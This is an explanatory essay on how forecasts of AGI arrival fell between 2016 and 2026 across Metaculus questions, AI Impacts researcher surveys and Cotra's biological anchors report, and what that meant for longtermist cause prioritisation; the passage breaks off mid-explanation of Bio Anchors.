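# How shorter AI timelines after GPT-3 and ChatGPT changed longtermist priorities

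## What did longtermists prioritize in 2020, and what is an AI timeline?

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority. Between 2020 and 2025, people and foundations acting on that view came to expect very capable artificial intelligence (AI) a decade or more earlier than before, and they moved money and careers toward AI. How much the earlier dates explain that shift, and whether they justify it, depends partly on what longtermists already prioritized in 2020.

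William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped start the effective altruism movement (which looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time), proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017. Until then, as MacAskill (2019) explains in *'Longtermism'*, people with this outlook mostly spoke of "x-risk reduction". An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. People can care about such risks without being longtermists, because if extinction this century is likely enough, people alive today have reason to prevent it. And a longtermist might prefer to improve political institutions or moral values rather than fight any particular catastrophe.

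In practice, longtermists mostly prioritized existential risks. In 2020 the career advice organization 80,000 Hours recommended work on AI, global catastrophic biological risks, nuclear security and extreme climate change, along with three broader causes: global priorities research, building effective altruism, and improving institutional decision-making. AI had topped its ranking since 2016, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. The largest longtermist funder was Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Much of the thinking about which risks mattered most came from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that has since closed.

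### Choosing between problems

These organisations shared a method for comparing causes. Open Philanthropy devised it, and 80,000 Hours developed it further with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute. The aim is to estimate how much good one more dollar, or one more year of somebody's work, would do in a given field. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, that quantity is the product of three terms:

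good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

*Scale* is how much better the world would be if somebody solved the whole problem. *Tractability*, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. *Neglectedness* depends on how much money and labour the problem already receives. An extra $1 million enlarges a $10 million field by 10 percent and a $1 billion field by 0.1 percent. If the two problems are equal in scale and tractability, the money does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field.

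Problems differ by powers of ten on each term, so 80,000 Hours scores them logarithmically, with two points for every tenfold difference. Because it takes a longtermist view, it judges scale mainly by existential risk. A problem scores 16 on scale if solving it would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, and 14 if solving it would cut the risk by 1 percentage point. Tractability is the hardest term to score because it requires guessing what future work will achieve.

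The formula doesn't include when a threat might arrive, so one that might arrive in ten years gets the same score as one that might arrive in eighty if their scale, tractability and neglectedness match. 80,000 Hours also concedes that it has no general way to account for the effort other people will put into a problem later, and a nearer date changes how much effort that will be.

### The estimates in *The Precipice*

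Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, made the best-known attempt to put numbers on scale in *The Precipice*, published in March 2020. One table gives his personal estimates of the chance that various threats will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) went through the main entries with him in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*.

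| Threat | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All threats together, including unforeseen ones | 1 in 6 |

"Unaligned" AI here means AI whose goals differ from what humans value. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes a future in which an AI system allows people to survive but they have no control over what becomes of them. He did not claim that unaligned AI would kill everyone.

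The argument for a gap in risk between natural and engineered pandemics starts from humanity's track record. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, and they almost certainly would not have if nature posed a 1 percent risk of extinction per century. That record is not evidence about the risk from engineered pathogens. Natural selection favours germs that spread, and killing the host often doesn't help them do so, whereas a military programme or an apocalyptic cult could select directly for lethality.

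AI ranked first in 2020, but not by enough to settle where additional money should go. Ord presented the figures as his own judgments, and cautioned in the book that each could easily be three times too high or too low. That puts AI between about 3 and 30 percent and engineered pandemics between about 1 and 10 percent, so the ranges overlap. He also told Wiblin and colleagues that somebody who put the AI risk at 2 percent would not be far from his own view and should not act very differently, yet 2 percent would place AI below engineered pandemics in his own table. Even if his estimates are right, the difference between 1 in 10 and 1 in 30 is only about one point on 80,000 Hours' scale, and a threefold disadvantage in neglectedness or tractability would cancel it.

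The early date that later became so prominent had little to do with this ranking. In an extract from the book, which appeared as Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), Ord wrote that even those who counselled caution thought AI of human breadth was "decades, not years" away. The live disagreement, as he saw it, was over whether a threat at that distance deserved concern yet. He thought it did, partly because preparing for it might take more than a couple of decades. (Privately he was less sure of the distance: he later recalled having hesitated to start the book because such AI might come too soon for it to matter.)

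### What a timeline is

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which AI of some stated level arrives. People usually summarize it by its median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. Forecasters who have different levels in mind can give different years without disagreeing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, but forecasters draw the line in different places. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers that Ord cites, respondents considered machines that could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and on average they gave even odds of that by 2061. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, who forecast its arrival for Open Philanthropy, defined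 it numerically as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

They can also name the same year and disagree a great deal. Suppose that in 2020 two people both have a median of 2050, with the following (invented) probabilities that AGI has arrived by each date:

| | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2070 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
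| Narrow forecast | 2% | 15% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Broad forecast | 25% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

Both forecasts have a median of 2050. But in the broad forecast, the chance that AGI arrives within ten years is more than twelve times as high, and there is also a 30 percent chance that it does not arrive this century. For a funder deciding on a five-year grant, the probability in the left-hand column probably matters more than the median.

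AI timeline forecasts tend to be broad and lopsided, with a peak fairly early and a long tail of later years. Ord's later essay *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, describes the 2026 forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and one of the best-known believers in early dates. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the single most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030 and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050, so reporting only the median would leave out most of his forecast.

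The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have also changed. Ord, following the policy researcher Helen Toner, notes that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant roughly ten to twenty years, while people with "long" timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive within thirty. By the mid-2020s, many defenders of "long" timelines expected human-level AI in ten or twenty years.

### From a date to a danger

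A timeline says nothing about whether the arrival of AGI would go badly. For that one needs the *conditional risk*, the probability of existential catastrophe given that advanced AI arrives. *Total risk* is the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by some stated date, and in the simplest case one gets it by multiplication:

total risk by a date = probability that advanced AI arrives by that date × conditional risk

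Ord's 1 in 10 is the product of two estimates. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he saw about a 50 percent chance of something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and about a 20 percent chance that humanity would lose control of its future if that happened. He took the 50 percent to be in line with expert opinion, although the 2016 survey's even odds by 2061 imply a higher chance over the full hundred years. He based the 20 percent on a broader argument that humans control their own future because of their cognitive abilities, that a more capable system would take that advantage away, and that the researchers trying to align such systems with human values were finding the task extremely difficult.

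If the conditional risk stays at 20 percent and AI becomes certain to arrive this century, Ord's total risk for the century doubles from 10 percent to 20 percent. Even earlier arrival dates cannot raise it further. They could, however, multiply the risk over the next decade many times. With the same conditional risk, the total risk by 2030 is 0.4 percent under the narrow forecast above and 5 percent under the broad one.

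The multiplication assumes that conditional risk is the same whenever AI arrives, but there is reason to doubt this. Ord expected people to respond as the dangers became more visible. His overall figure of 1 in 6 already allows for that response, and he put the risk at about 1 in 3 if the world carried on mostly ignoring these threats. AI is plausibly more dangerous if it arrives before much of that response. Suppose early arrival carries a 30 percent risk and late arrival 10 percent. Someone who thinks the two equally likely has an average conditional risk of 20 percent. If they later put the chance of early arrival at 80 percent, the average rises to 26 percent, even though their opinion about how hard AI is to control hasn't changed. A rise in someone's stated conditional risk may therefore only reflect a change in when they expect AI to arrive.

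### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

In May 2020, OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, described its language model GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), over a hundred times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. It could perform tasks it hadn't been explicitly trained for, given a handful of examples or none. This mattered to forecasters because larger models were better at it. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose steadily from the smallest version of the model to the largest. If more scale kept bringing more general ability, forecasters might be able to predict AGI by predicting computing power. They could start such a calculation from GPT-3's training, which took about 10^23 arithmetic operations according to Astral Codex Ten's *What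 Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT that November as a free research preview that anyone could talk to. It mattered to forecasters less for any new abilities than for making existing ones easier to see. *Updating my AI timelines*, an online post by a forecaster whose own statistical model had a median of 2037, says that experience with language models, including ChatGPT, had removed a doubt about what such models could do. It attributes this change of mind to the forecaster's earlier ignorance, not to any major new capability in the underlying model.

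Another participant in the *Updating my AI timelines* discussion drew a different lesson from much the same observations. ChatGPT did not shorten this person's median timeline, which already fell between 2032 and 2042, but it did raise their estimate of the risk. Either a shorter timeline or a higher risk estimate could send more money toward AI. But AI already ranked above pandemics in 2020, when most people thought it was decades away, so it is unclear how much a nearer date added to its priority.

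## How far did forecast dates for AGI fall?

Two groups of people have answered the same questions about AGI often enough to show a trend. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who have published machine-learning papers four times since 2016. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, anyone can enter and later revise a prediction, and the site combines these into a running median. Each group has answered two versions of the question, which gives four series of forecasts. The latest median in each series is between 19 and 40 years earlier than the first one in the table below. But the medians fell at different times, and the latest one in one series is still 2098.

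| Forecast made | Every task (AI researchers) | Every occupation (AI researchers) | Weakly general AI (public forecasters) | First general AI (public forecasters) | Other panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What has to arrive | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | One system that passes four tests within reach of a typical college graduate | One system that passes harder tests, including a two-hour Turing test and robotic assembly | As stated in each entry |
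| May–June 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | | | |
| Late 2019 | | | | | 2060: machines can do almost every task that humans do now |
| Early 2020 | | | 2050 | | |
| August 2020 | | | 2032 | | |
| October 2021 | | | 2047 | | |
| Spring 2022 | | | 2042, then 2036 | 2057 | |
| Summer 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | | | |
| Spring 2023 | | | January 2026 | October 2031 | |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | | | |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | | | |
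| August 2025 | | | April 2027 | | |
| October 2025 | | | October 2027 | June 2033 | |
| April–May 2026 | | | | | 2050, if before 2100: AI outdoes top experts at 90 percent of non-physical work |
| June 2026 | | | June 2028 | February 2033 | |
| July 2026 | | | August 2028 | October 2032 | |
| October 2026 | | | September 2027 | November 2030 | |

### Two questions on Metaculus

The easier Metaculus question concerns "weakly general" AI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posted it on 18 January 2020. An early version had a grander title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, for what were much the same tests. A single system has to be able to do four things:

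- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the type that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
- score at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas, short puzzles in which the reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
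- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms on less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in the game, so four specialist programs joined together would not qualify. A public demonstration or a credible statement from the developers settles the question. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it.

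The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened on 23 August 2020. Its Turing test lasts two hours, the judges try to expose the machine, and participants can exchange images and audio files as well as text, according to the criteria copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that mirrors the question. The system also needs expertise in many fields, good results on difficult intelligence tests, and enough robotic skill to assemble a model car from instructions, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). The organizers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave their superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy on shorter-run questions) a similar question with the same two-hour Turing test.

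People who quote "the Metaculus date for AGI" often don't say whether they mean the weakly general or the general question, so their figures seem contradictory. The median has been quoted as 2032 in August 2020, 2047 in October 2021 and mid-2057 in spring 2022. The first two dates almost certainly belong to the weakly general question. The forecasters who cited them in spring 2022 were discussing a median that had just dropped six years to 2036, so it must have been about 2042 before the drop. The Decoder gives October 2042 for the weakly general question at roughly that time, and mid-2057 for the general one. Over the following year, the weakly general median fell to January 2026, and the general median fell by nearly 26 years to October 2031. In the table, only the AI researchers' date for full automation fell by more between consecutive forecasts.

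### Did GPT-3 and ChatGPT cause the fall?

The median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was thirty years away in early 2020 and twelve years away by August. The question on general AI opened that August, and by early 2026 its median had been in the early 2030s for about three years. These figures don't fit the popular account, in which GPT-3 and then ChatGPT shocked forecasters into earlier and earlier dates. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), for example, says the Metaculus median was about fifty years away in 2020, came down to 2033 by early 2026, and was falling faster all the time.

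Around the time of GPT-3, the median forecast for weakly general AI dropped from 2050 in early 2020 to 2032 in August. But only about 20 people were forecasting at the start, so a few newcomers could have moved the median a long way. It was still 2032 in November 2020, but by October 2021 it had risen by fifteen years. One explanation suggested at the time was that forecasters had been expecting GPT-4 and no announcement had come.

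The general question has a similar history. In March 2023, readers plotted its forecasts in the comments under Chris_Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), a post on the website LessWrong. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, saw the dates drift later throughout 2021 and then drop sharply in 2022 and 2023. Another reader thought nearly all of the drop had come in one step in early 2022, and that the forecasts had been fairly flat since. If so, most of the drop came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

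These estimates were read off a noisy scatterplot, and nobody could date the turning point to a particular month. Gwern thought it looked like December 2021 but couldn't name anything that had happened then. A turn a few months later would be easier to explain, because in the first half of 2022 Google and DeepMind described several stronger models, including PaLM, Chinchilla, Flamingo and Gato, and OpenAI presented the image generator DALL-E 2. Researchers were also starting to notice chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. These developments reached a much smaller audience than ChatGPT did, but people who forecast AGI dates as a hobby were likely to read the papers.

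ChatGPT may have had a larger effect on the weakly general question. The median forecast for that question fell from 2036 in spring 2022 to January 2026 a year later, but it is unclear how much of that ten-year drop came after ChatGPT's release in November. The popular account is therefore right that forecast dates fell over the whole period. It is wrong about GPT-3, after which the dates moved later, and probably wrong about the general question, where most of the change came before ChatGPT.

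The same LessWrong readers also extrapolated the trend. A straight line through all the general forecasts fell by 5.5 years per calendar year, so the forecast date would equal the current date on 9 October 2025. A line through only the forecasts made since the start of 2022 fell by 16 years per year and reached that point on 31 October 2023. Both dates have passed, and the question is still open.

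### How a median moves when nobody changes their mind

A Metaculus median can fall because forecasters revise their views or because new forecasters join. In the month around the drop to 2036 in spring 2022, the number of forecasters on the question grew from 284 to 354, with about 60 of them joining within a few days. At the time, people were anxiously discussing the new papers on forums where many AI forecasters spend time. The newcomers may have read the papers carefully, or they may have followed the crowd. They had little incentive not to follow it, since a forecast for the 2030s brings no reward for many years.

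Metaculus also gives recent predictions more weight than old ones. This is sensible, because many people make a forecast and never return to it, and a plain median would lag behind events. But it amplifies the effect of a sudden influx. Suppose 300 people have made forecasts spread evenly from 2030 to 2055, so that the median is mid-2042. Seventy newcomers then all name 2033. If everybody counts equally, the median falls to 2039. If each newcomer counts three times as much as each of the others, it falls to 2033. None of the original 300 has changed their mind. (The numbers are invented, apart from the seventy newcomers, and the site's actual weights are more complicated.)

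Different people also answer different questions, so their forecasts may not fit together. On 26 October 2026, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027. On a separate question, forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI to follow 28.1 months later, in January 2030. Yet the median for the first general AI system was November 2030, ten months after the implied date for superintelligence. These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because medians of lopsided distributions don't simply add up, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. One of Chris_Leong's readers had noticed the same kind of mismatch in March 2023, and forecasters still hadn't removed it more than three years later.

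The criteria are a worse problem than the weighting. When the weakly general median fell to 2036, one forecaster objected that the question was about a single system solving four tasks that AI had nearly solved already, and that such a system would fall well short of automating all human work. A longtermist worried about losing control to machines has no special reason to care when an AI system masters *Montezuma's Revenge*. But some of the conditions are so peculiar that a far more capable system could fail them. A language model trained on much of the public web could be disqualified, however good its mathematics is, because it has probably seen more than ten SAT exams. Developers also have little reason to run a 2020 list of tests on their newest models to settle a Metaculus question.

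This may be why the date for weakly general AI kept moving later once it was close. In spring 2023 the median was January 2026. On 18 July 2025 Metaculus put it at 2 May 2027, with the middle half of the distribution running from December 2025 to May 2030. It was 19 April 2027 at the end of August 2025 and October 2027 that October. Metaculus put it at June 2028 on 20 June 2026, and by late July it had reached August 2028. Over those three years the expected wait shrank only from a little under three years to about two. The later dates may only reflect forecasters learning how awkward the question was to resolve, but someone following the headline date would have concluded that AI progress was disappointing forecasters.

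By October 2026 the median had moved earlier again, by almost a year, to September 2027. The lower quartile on Metaculus was then 23 September 2026, a month in the past. The question resolves to the date when somebody first publicly described the qualifying system, even if the judges recognize it later, so some forecasters may think such a system already exists. Others may not have updated their forecasts for a while. In either case, the forecasts are partly about how the judges will rule.

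The general question is a little better because its tests are harder and include some physical work. Its median has fallen by 27 years since early 2022, and 26 years of that drop had happened by spring 2023. Since then, the median has stayed between 2030 and 2033. It had reached April 2030 by February 2025, had risen to June 2033 by October 2025, and was at November 2030 a year later, when the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Anyone who moved money or changed career in 2024 or 2025 because "timelines were getting shorter" was either not relying on this series or acting late on an earlier change.

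### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts chooses its respondents more systematically. It invites everyone who published at certain leading machine-learning conferences, so excitement on a forum can't bring in extra respondents. It also asks about a more demanding milestone. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined the same way since 2016, is reached when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

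Each respondent to a timing question gives three points on a curve. Half of them name the years by which they would give HLMI a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. The other half state its probability by three fixed dates, usually ten, twenty and fifty years away. The analysts then fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that can have a long tail of late years, to each person's three points. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that person *i*'s curve assigns to arrival by year *t*, the combined forecast of *n* people is their average:

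*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] ÷ *n*

The headline date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50 percent, not the date named by a typical respondent. It depends on how the curves are fitted and combined, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgment. For example, a gamma curve eventually rises to 100 percent, so it can't represent the view of a respondent who suspects that HLMI will never come.

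For the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 authors from two 2015 conferences, and 352 responded. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 10 percent chance within nine years and a 50 percent chance by 2061, the date Ord cited. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference. A 44-year gap between researchers who attend the same conferences suggests that technical knowledge isn't settling the answer.

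The date hardly moved over the next six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a different team's survey of machine-learning researchers, conducted in late 2019. Its definition required machines to do almost every task humans can do now, and the resulting date was 2060. The team also resurveyed a small group who had answered in 2016. Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant. In the summer of 2022, about 700 researchers answered AI Impacts' second survey and put HLMI at 2060, one year earlier than in 2016. (AI Impacts first published 2059 and later corrected it.) By then GPT-3 was two years old, and the papers that coincided with the drop on Metaculus were already out.

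The big change came in the third survey, in October 2023, when the median forecast for HLMI fell to 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the survey fourteen months before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents answered the HLMI question. Between the two surveys, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, its competitors had released chatbots, and two widely publicized letters had warned about the dangers of AI. The timing therefore fits the popular story about ChatGPT fairly well for researchers, though not for the Metaculus forecasters.

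A change in the sample probably doesn't explain the drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues rather than two, but Grace and colleagues found that the additional venues made no notable difference. The wording of the question doesn't explain the drop either, though it makes the size uncertain. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates put HLMI 34 years away, while those who gave dates for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away, a gap larger than the whole shift since 2022. But even 34 years is shorter than the 37 years that the 2022 survey found with both versions combined.

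It is less clear what the researchers had changed their minds about. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 questions about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The expected dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven of the 32 moved later. This is partly because most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates could not have moved thirteen years earlier. Still, many researchers seem to have shortened their estimates for individual tasks less than their estimates of the time between those tasks and a machine that can do everything.

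AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio, gives the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as 2042. AI Impacts sent the survey to 19,874 addresses, and about 10 percent of the recipients replied. After it removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. Between 2016 and the end of 2024, the researchers' expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that drop come from the passage of time and the other 19 from a change of opinion, nearly all of it after the summer of 2022.

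It's hard to say which way the sample leans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. But Portfolio reports that the fourth survey probably included too few people from the companies building the most advanced systems, because those people publish less and less at academic conferences. They tend to expect AGI earlier than academics do. The results were also more than 18 months old by the time anyone outside AI Impacts could read them.

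### Every task, but not every job

The same surveys also asked some respondents about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 they put it 122 years away, in 2138. The forecast rose to 2164 in 2022, then fell to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 at the end of 2024. The 48-year drop between 2022 and 2023 was far larger than the drop for HLMI, but the 2023 date was still seven decades later than the one for HLMI.

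The two answers should be close together. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation too, or very nearly. *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, shows how strange the combination is. If the researchers mean both answers, they expect AI to do everything better than people, including AI research, but still be unable to take over every job for another two generations.

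Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the gap exists, but offer several possibilities. The HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the occupation question doesn't, so some of the later dates may allow for wars or other catastrophes. Respondents may picture physical work when they read "occupation" and mental work when they read "task". They may also be estimating when employers will actually replace all workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Before the question about all occupations, they estimate dates for a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher, and then think of a job that machines would take over last, which may remind them of difficulties they overlook when asked about "every task".

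The 2016 data lend some support to that last explanation. Researchers who had studied in Asia put HLMI 30 years away but the automation of AI researchers 109 years away. European respondents put the automation of AI researchers 80 years away, and North Americans about 124. HLMI includes the ability to do AI research, so a consistent forecast can't put the automation of AI researchers later than HLMI. AI Impacts assigns its questions at random, so different people may have answered the two questions, but that shouldn't produce a gap of 79 years. Machine-learning researchers know better than anyone what AI research involves, and when they considered that job in particular, they gave dates decades later.

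It isn't obvious which answer to believe. The HLMI question has more respondents and has become the standard one to quote. The occupation question makes people think about concrete cases, which usually improves a forecast, but its dates look too late to many people who have used recent AI systems. The gap between the two answers narrowed from 104 years in 2022 to 56 at the end of 2024. Both dates moved earlier after the summer of 2022, which matters most for this history because it holds whichever answer is better, but the answers are much less useful to someone who needs a specific year to plan around.

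### Forecasters who still expect a long wait

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters on AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee 2026), a Korean essay on how to score AGI predictions, the panel's definition required AI to outperform the top tenth of human experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The median forecast was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

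Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median probability for that was 80 percent. They therefore gave AGI only about a 40 percent chance (half of 80 percent) of arriving by 2050, and their unconditional median would be later than that. This makes their dates hard to compare with the Metaculus forecasts, which have no such condition. A few weeks later, the Metaculus forecast on the general question was February 2033.

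The definition accounts for some of the difference of seventeen years, since outperforming top experts across most office work is harder than passing a list of tests. It can't account for all of it. HLMI is more demanding than the panel's AGI in most respects, because it includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people, and yet the conference authors had put it at 2042 a year and a half before. The panel's experts and superforecasters simply expect slower progress. (That caution has a poor recent record: Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts did.)

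The panel's experts also disagree with one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in an earlier round, in 2025, a quarter of them gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30 percent. They disagreed this much even though the question was well defined and didn't depend on what "general" means.

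Other forecasters avoid these difficulties by not defining AGI. According to Lee, the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027" and gave no criteria for it. Metaculus forecasters had almost the same date for the weakly general question, but that question has written criteria, which include an Atari game from 1984.

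## How did the biological anchors report set a date, and why did its author revise it?

Ajeya Cotra tried to derive a date for transformative AI (TAI) from estimates that other people could inspect and change, whereas surveys and running medians give a date without the reasoning behind it. She wrote her report for Open Philanthropy, mostly between May 2019 and July 2020, and GPT-3 appeared shortly before she finished. She posted a 169-page draft online that September. People call it the biological anchors report, or Bio Anchors, because Cotra used facts about brains, genes and evolution to guess how much computation TAI would take.

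Cotra first estimated how many arithmetic operations training TAI would take with the methods of 2020. She then estimated how many operations the best-funded developer could afford in each later year. Better algorithms achieve more with the same computation, so she counted algorithmic improvements as extra operations and called the adjusted total *effective compute*. For example, Open Philanthropy suggests that one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. TAI becomes affordable once effective compute reaches the amount that training requires. These amounts are so large and uncertain that Cotra compared them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

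### How much computation would training take?

Cotra's main estimate starts from the human brain. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had recently estimated how much computation a brain does. It has about 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal corresponds to about one arithmetic operation. That makes about 10^15 operations per second, within a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17. After comparing how well human engineering and evolution perform in other cases, Cotra allowed AI ten times as much computation, so she estimated that a model with human abilities would use about 10^16 operations per second.

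Training such a model takes far more computation than running it:

training computation = operations per second of running × seconds per data point × number of data points

The number of data points depends on the size of the model. At ten operations per parameter, 10^16 operations per second implies about 10^15 parameters, several thousand times as many as GPT-3 had. Experiments with language models suggested that the amount of data should rise in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power of 0.8. Cotra's median estimate was about 22 trillion data points.

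The number of seconds per data point is harder to estimate. Cotra called it the *effective horizon length*, and it is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether it did well. It is about one second for predicting the next word of a text, and might be years for running a company. Writing a book could have a short horizon if a model can learn to do it by learning to write good sentences, or a long one if only the finished book shows whether the writing was any good. Cotra didn't claim to know which horizon applies to TAI, so she made three versions of the estimate, with horizons of minutes, hours and years. Each step up adds about three orders of magnitude.

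Cotra added three anchors that don't depend on the size of a brain-like model. The *lifetime anchor* is the computation a brain does while a person grows up, or 10^15 operations per second for about a billion seconds. The *evolution anchor* is the computation done by every nervous system in the history of life. She estimated this by multiplying 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals alive at any time and by 10^5 operations per second for each animal. This treats all animals as nematode worms, which are so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total. The *genome anchor* treats human DNA as a compact program that can grow into a brain. This program has only about 750 million parameters, but each version would need a long time to develop before anyone could judge it.

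| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^24 | 5% |
| Brain-sized model, short horizon | 10^30 | 20% |
| Brain-sized model, medium horizon | 10^33 | 30% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized model, long horizon | 10^36 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

The amounts in the table are rounded central values. Cotra gave each anchor a broad distribution because any one could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

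The lifetime anchor deserves its low weight because it is only about ten times the computation that went into GPT-3. If that were enough, developers would have been about to build TAI by accident. The evolution anchor works best as an upper bound, since much of what evolution did had nothing to do with intelligence. Without the evolution anchor and the possibility that nothing would suffice, the weights add up to 80 percent, which was Cotra's probability that the methods of 2020 would produce TAI with a large but not astronomically large amount of computation.

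### How the computation became a date

At 2020 prices, a dollar bought about 10^17 operations by Cotra's estimate. A training run of 10^33 operations would therefore have cost ten quadrillion dollars, more than a hundred times the yearly output of the world economy. She forecast three changes that would close the gap:

affordable effective compute = dollars spent on the largest training run × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms

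She assumed that *operations per dollar* would double every two and a half years. She expected *spending* to rise quickly at first, because the largest training runs were still cheap for a big technology company, and more slowly once a single run cost tens of billions of dollars.

For *algorithmic progress*, she relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown (2020). They retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three years. She argued that researchers had been able to work directly on image recognition, whereas nobody could measure progress toward a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate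 advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model.

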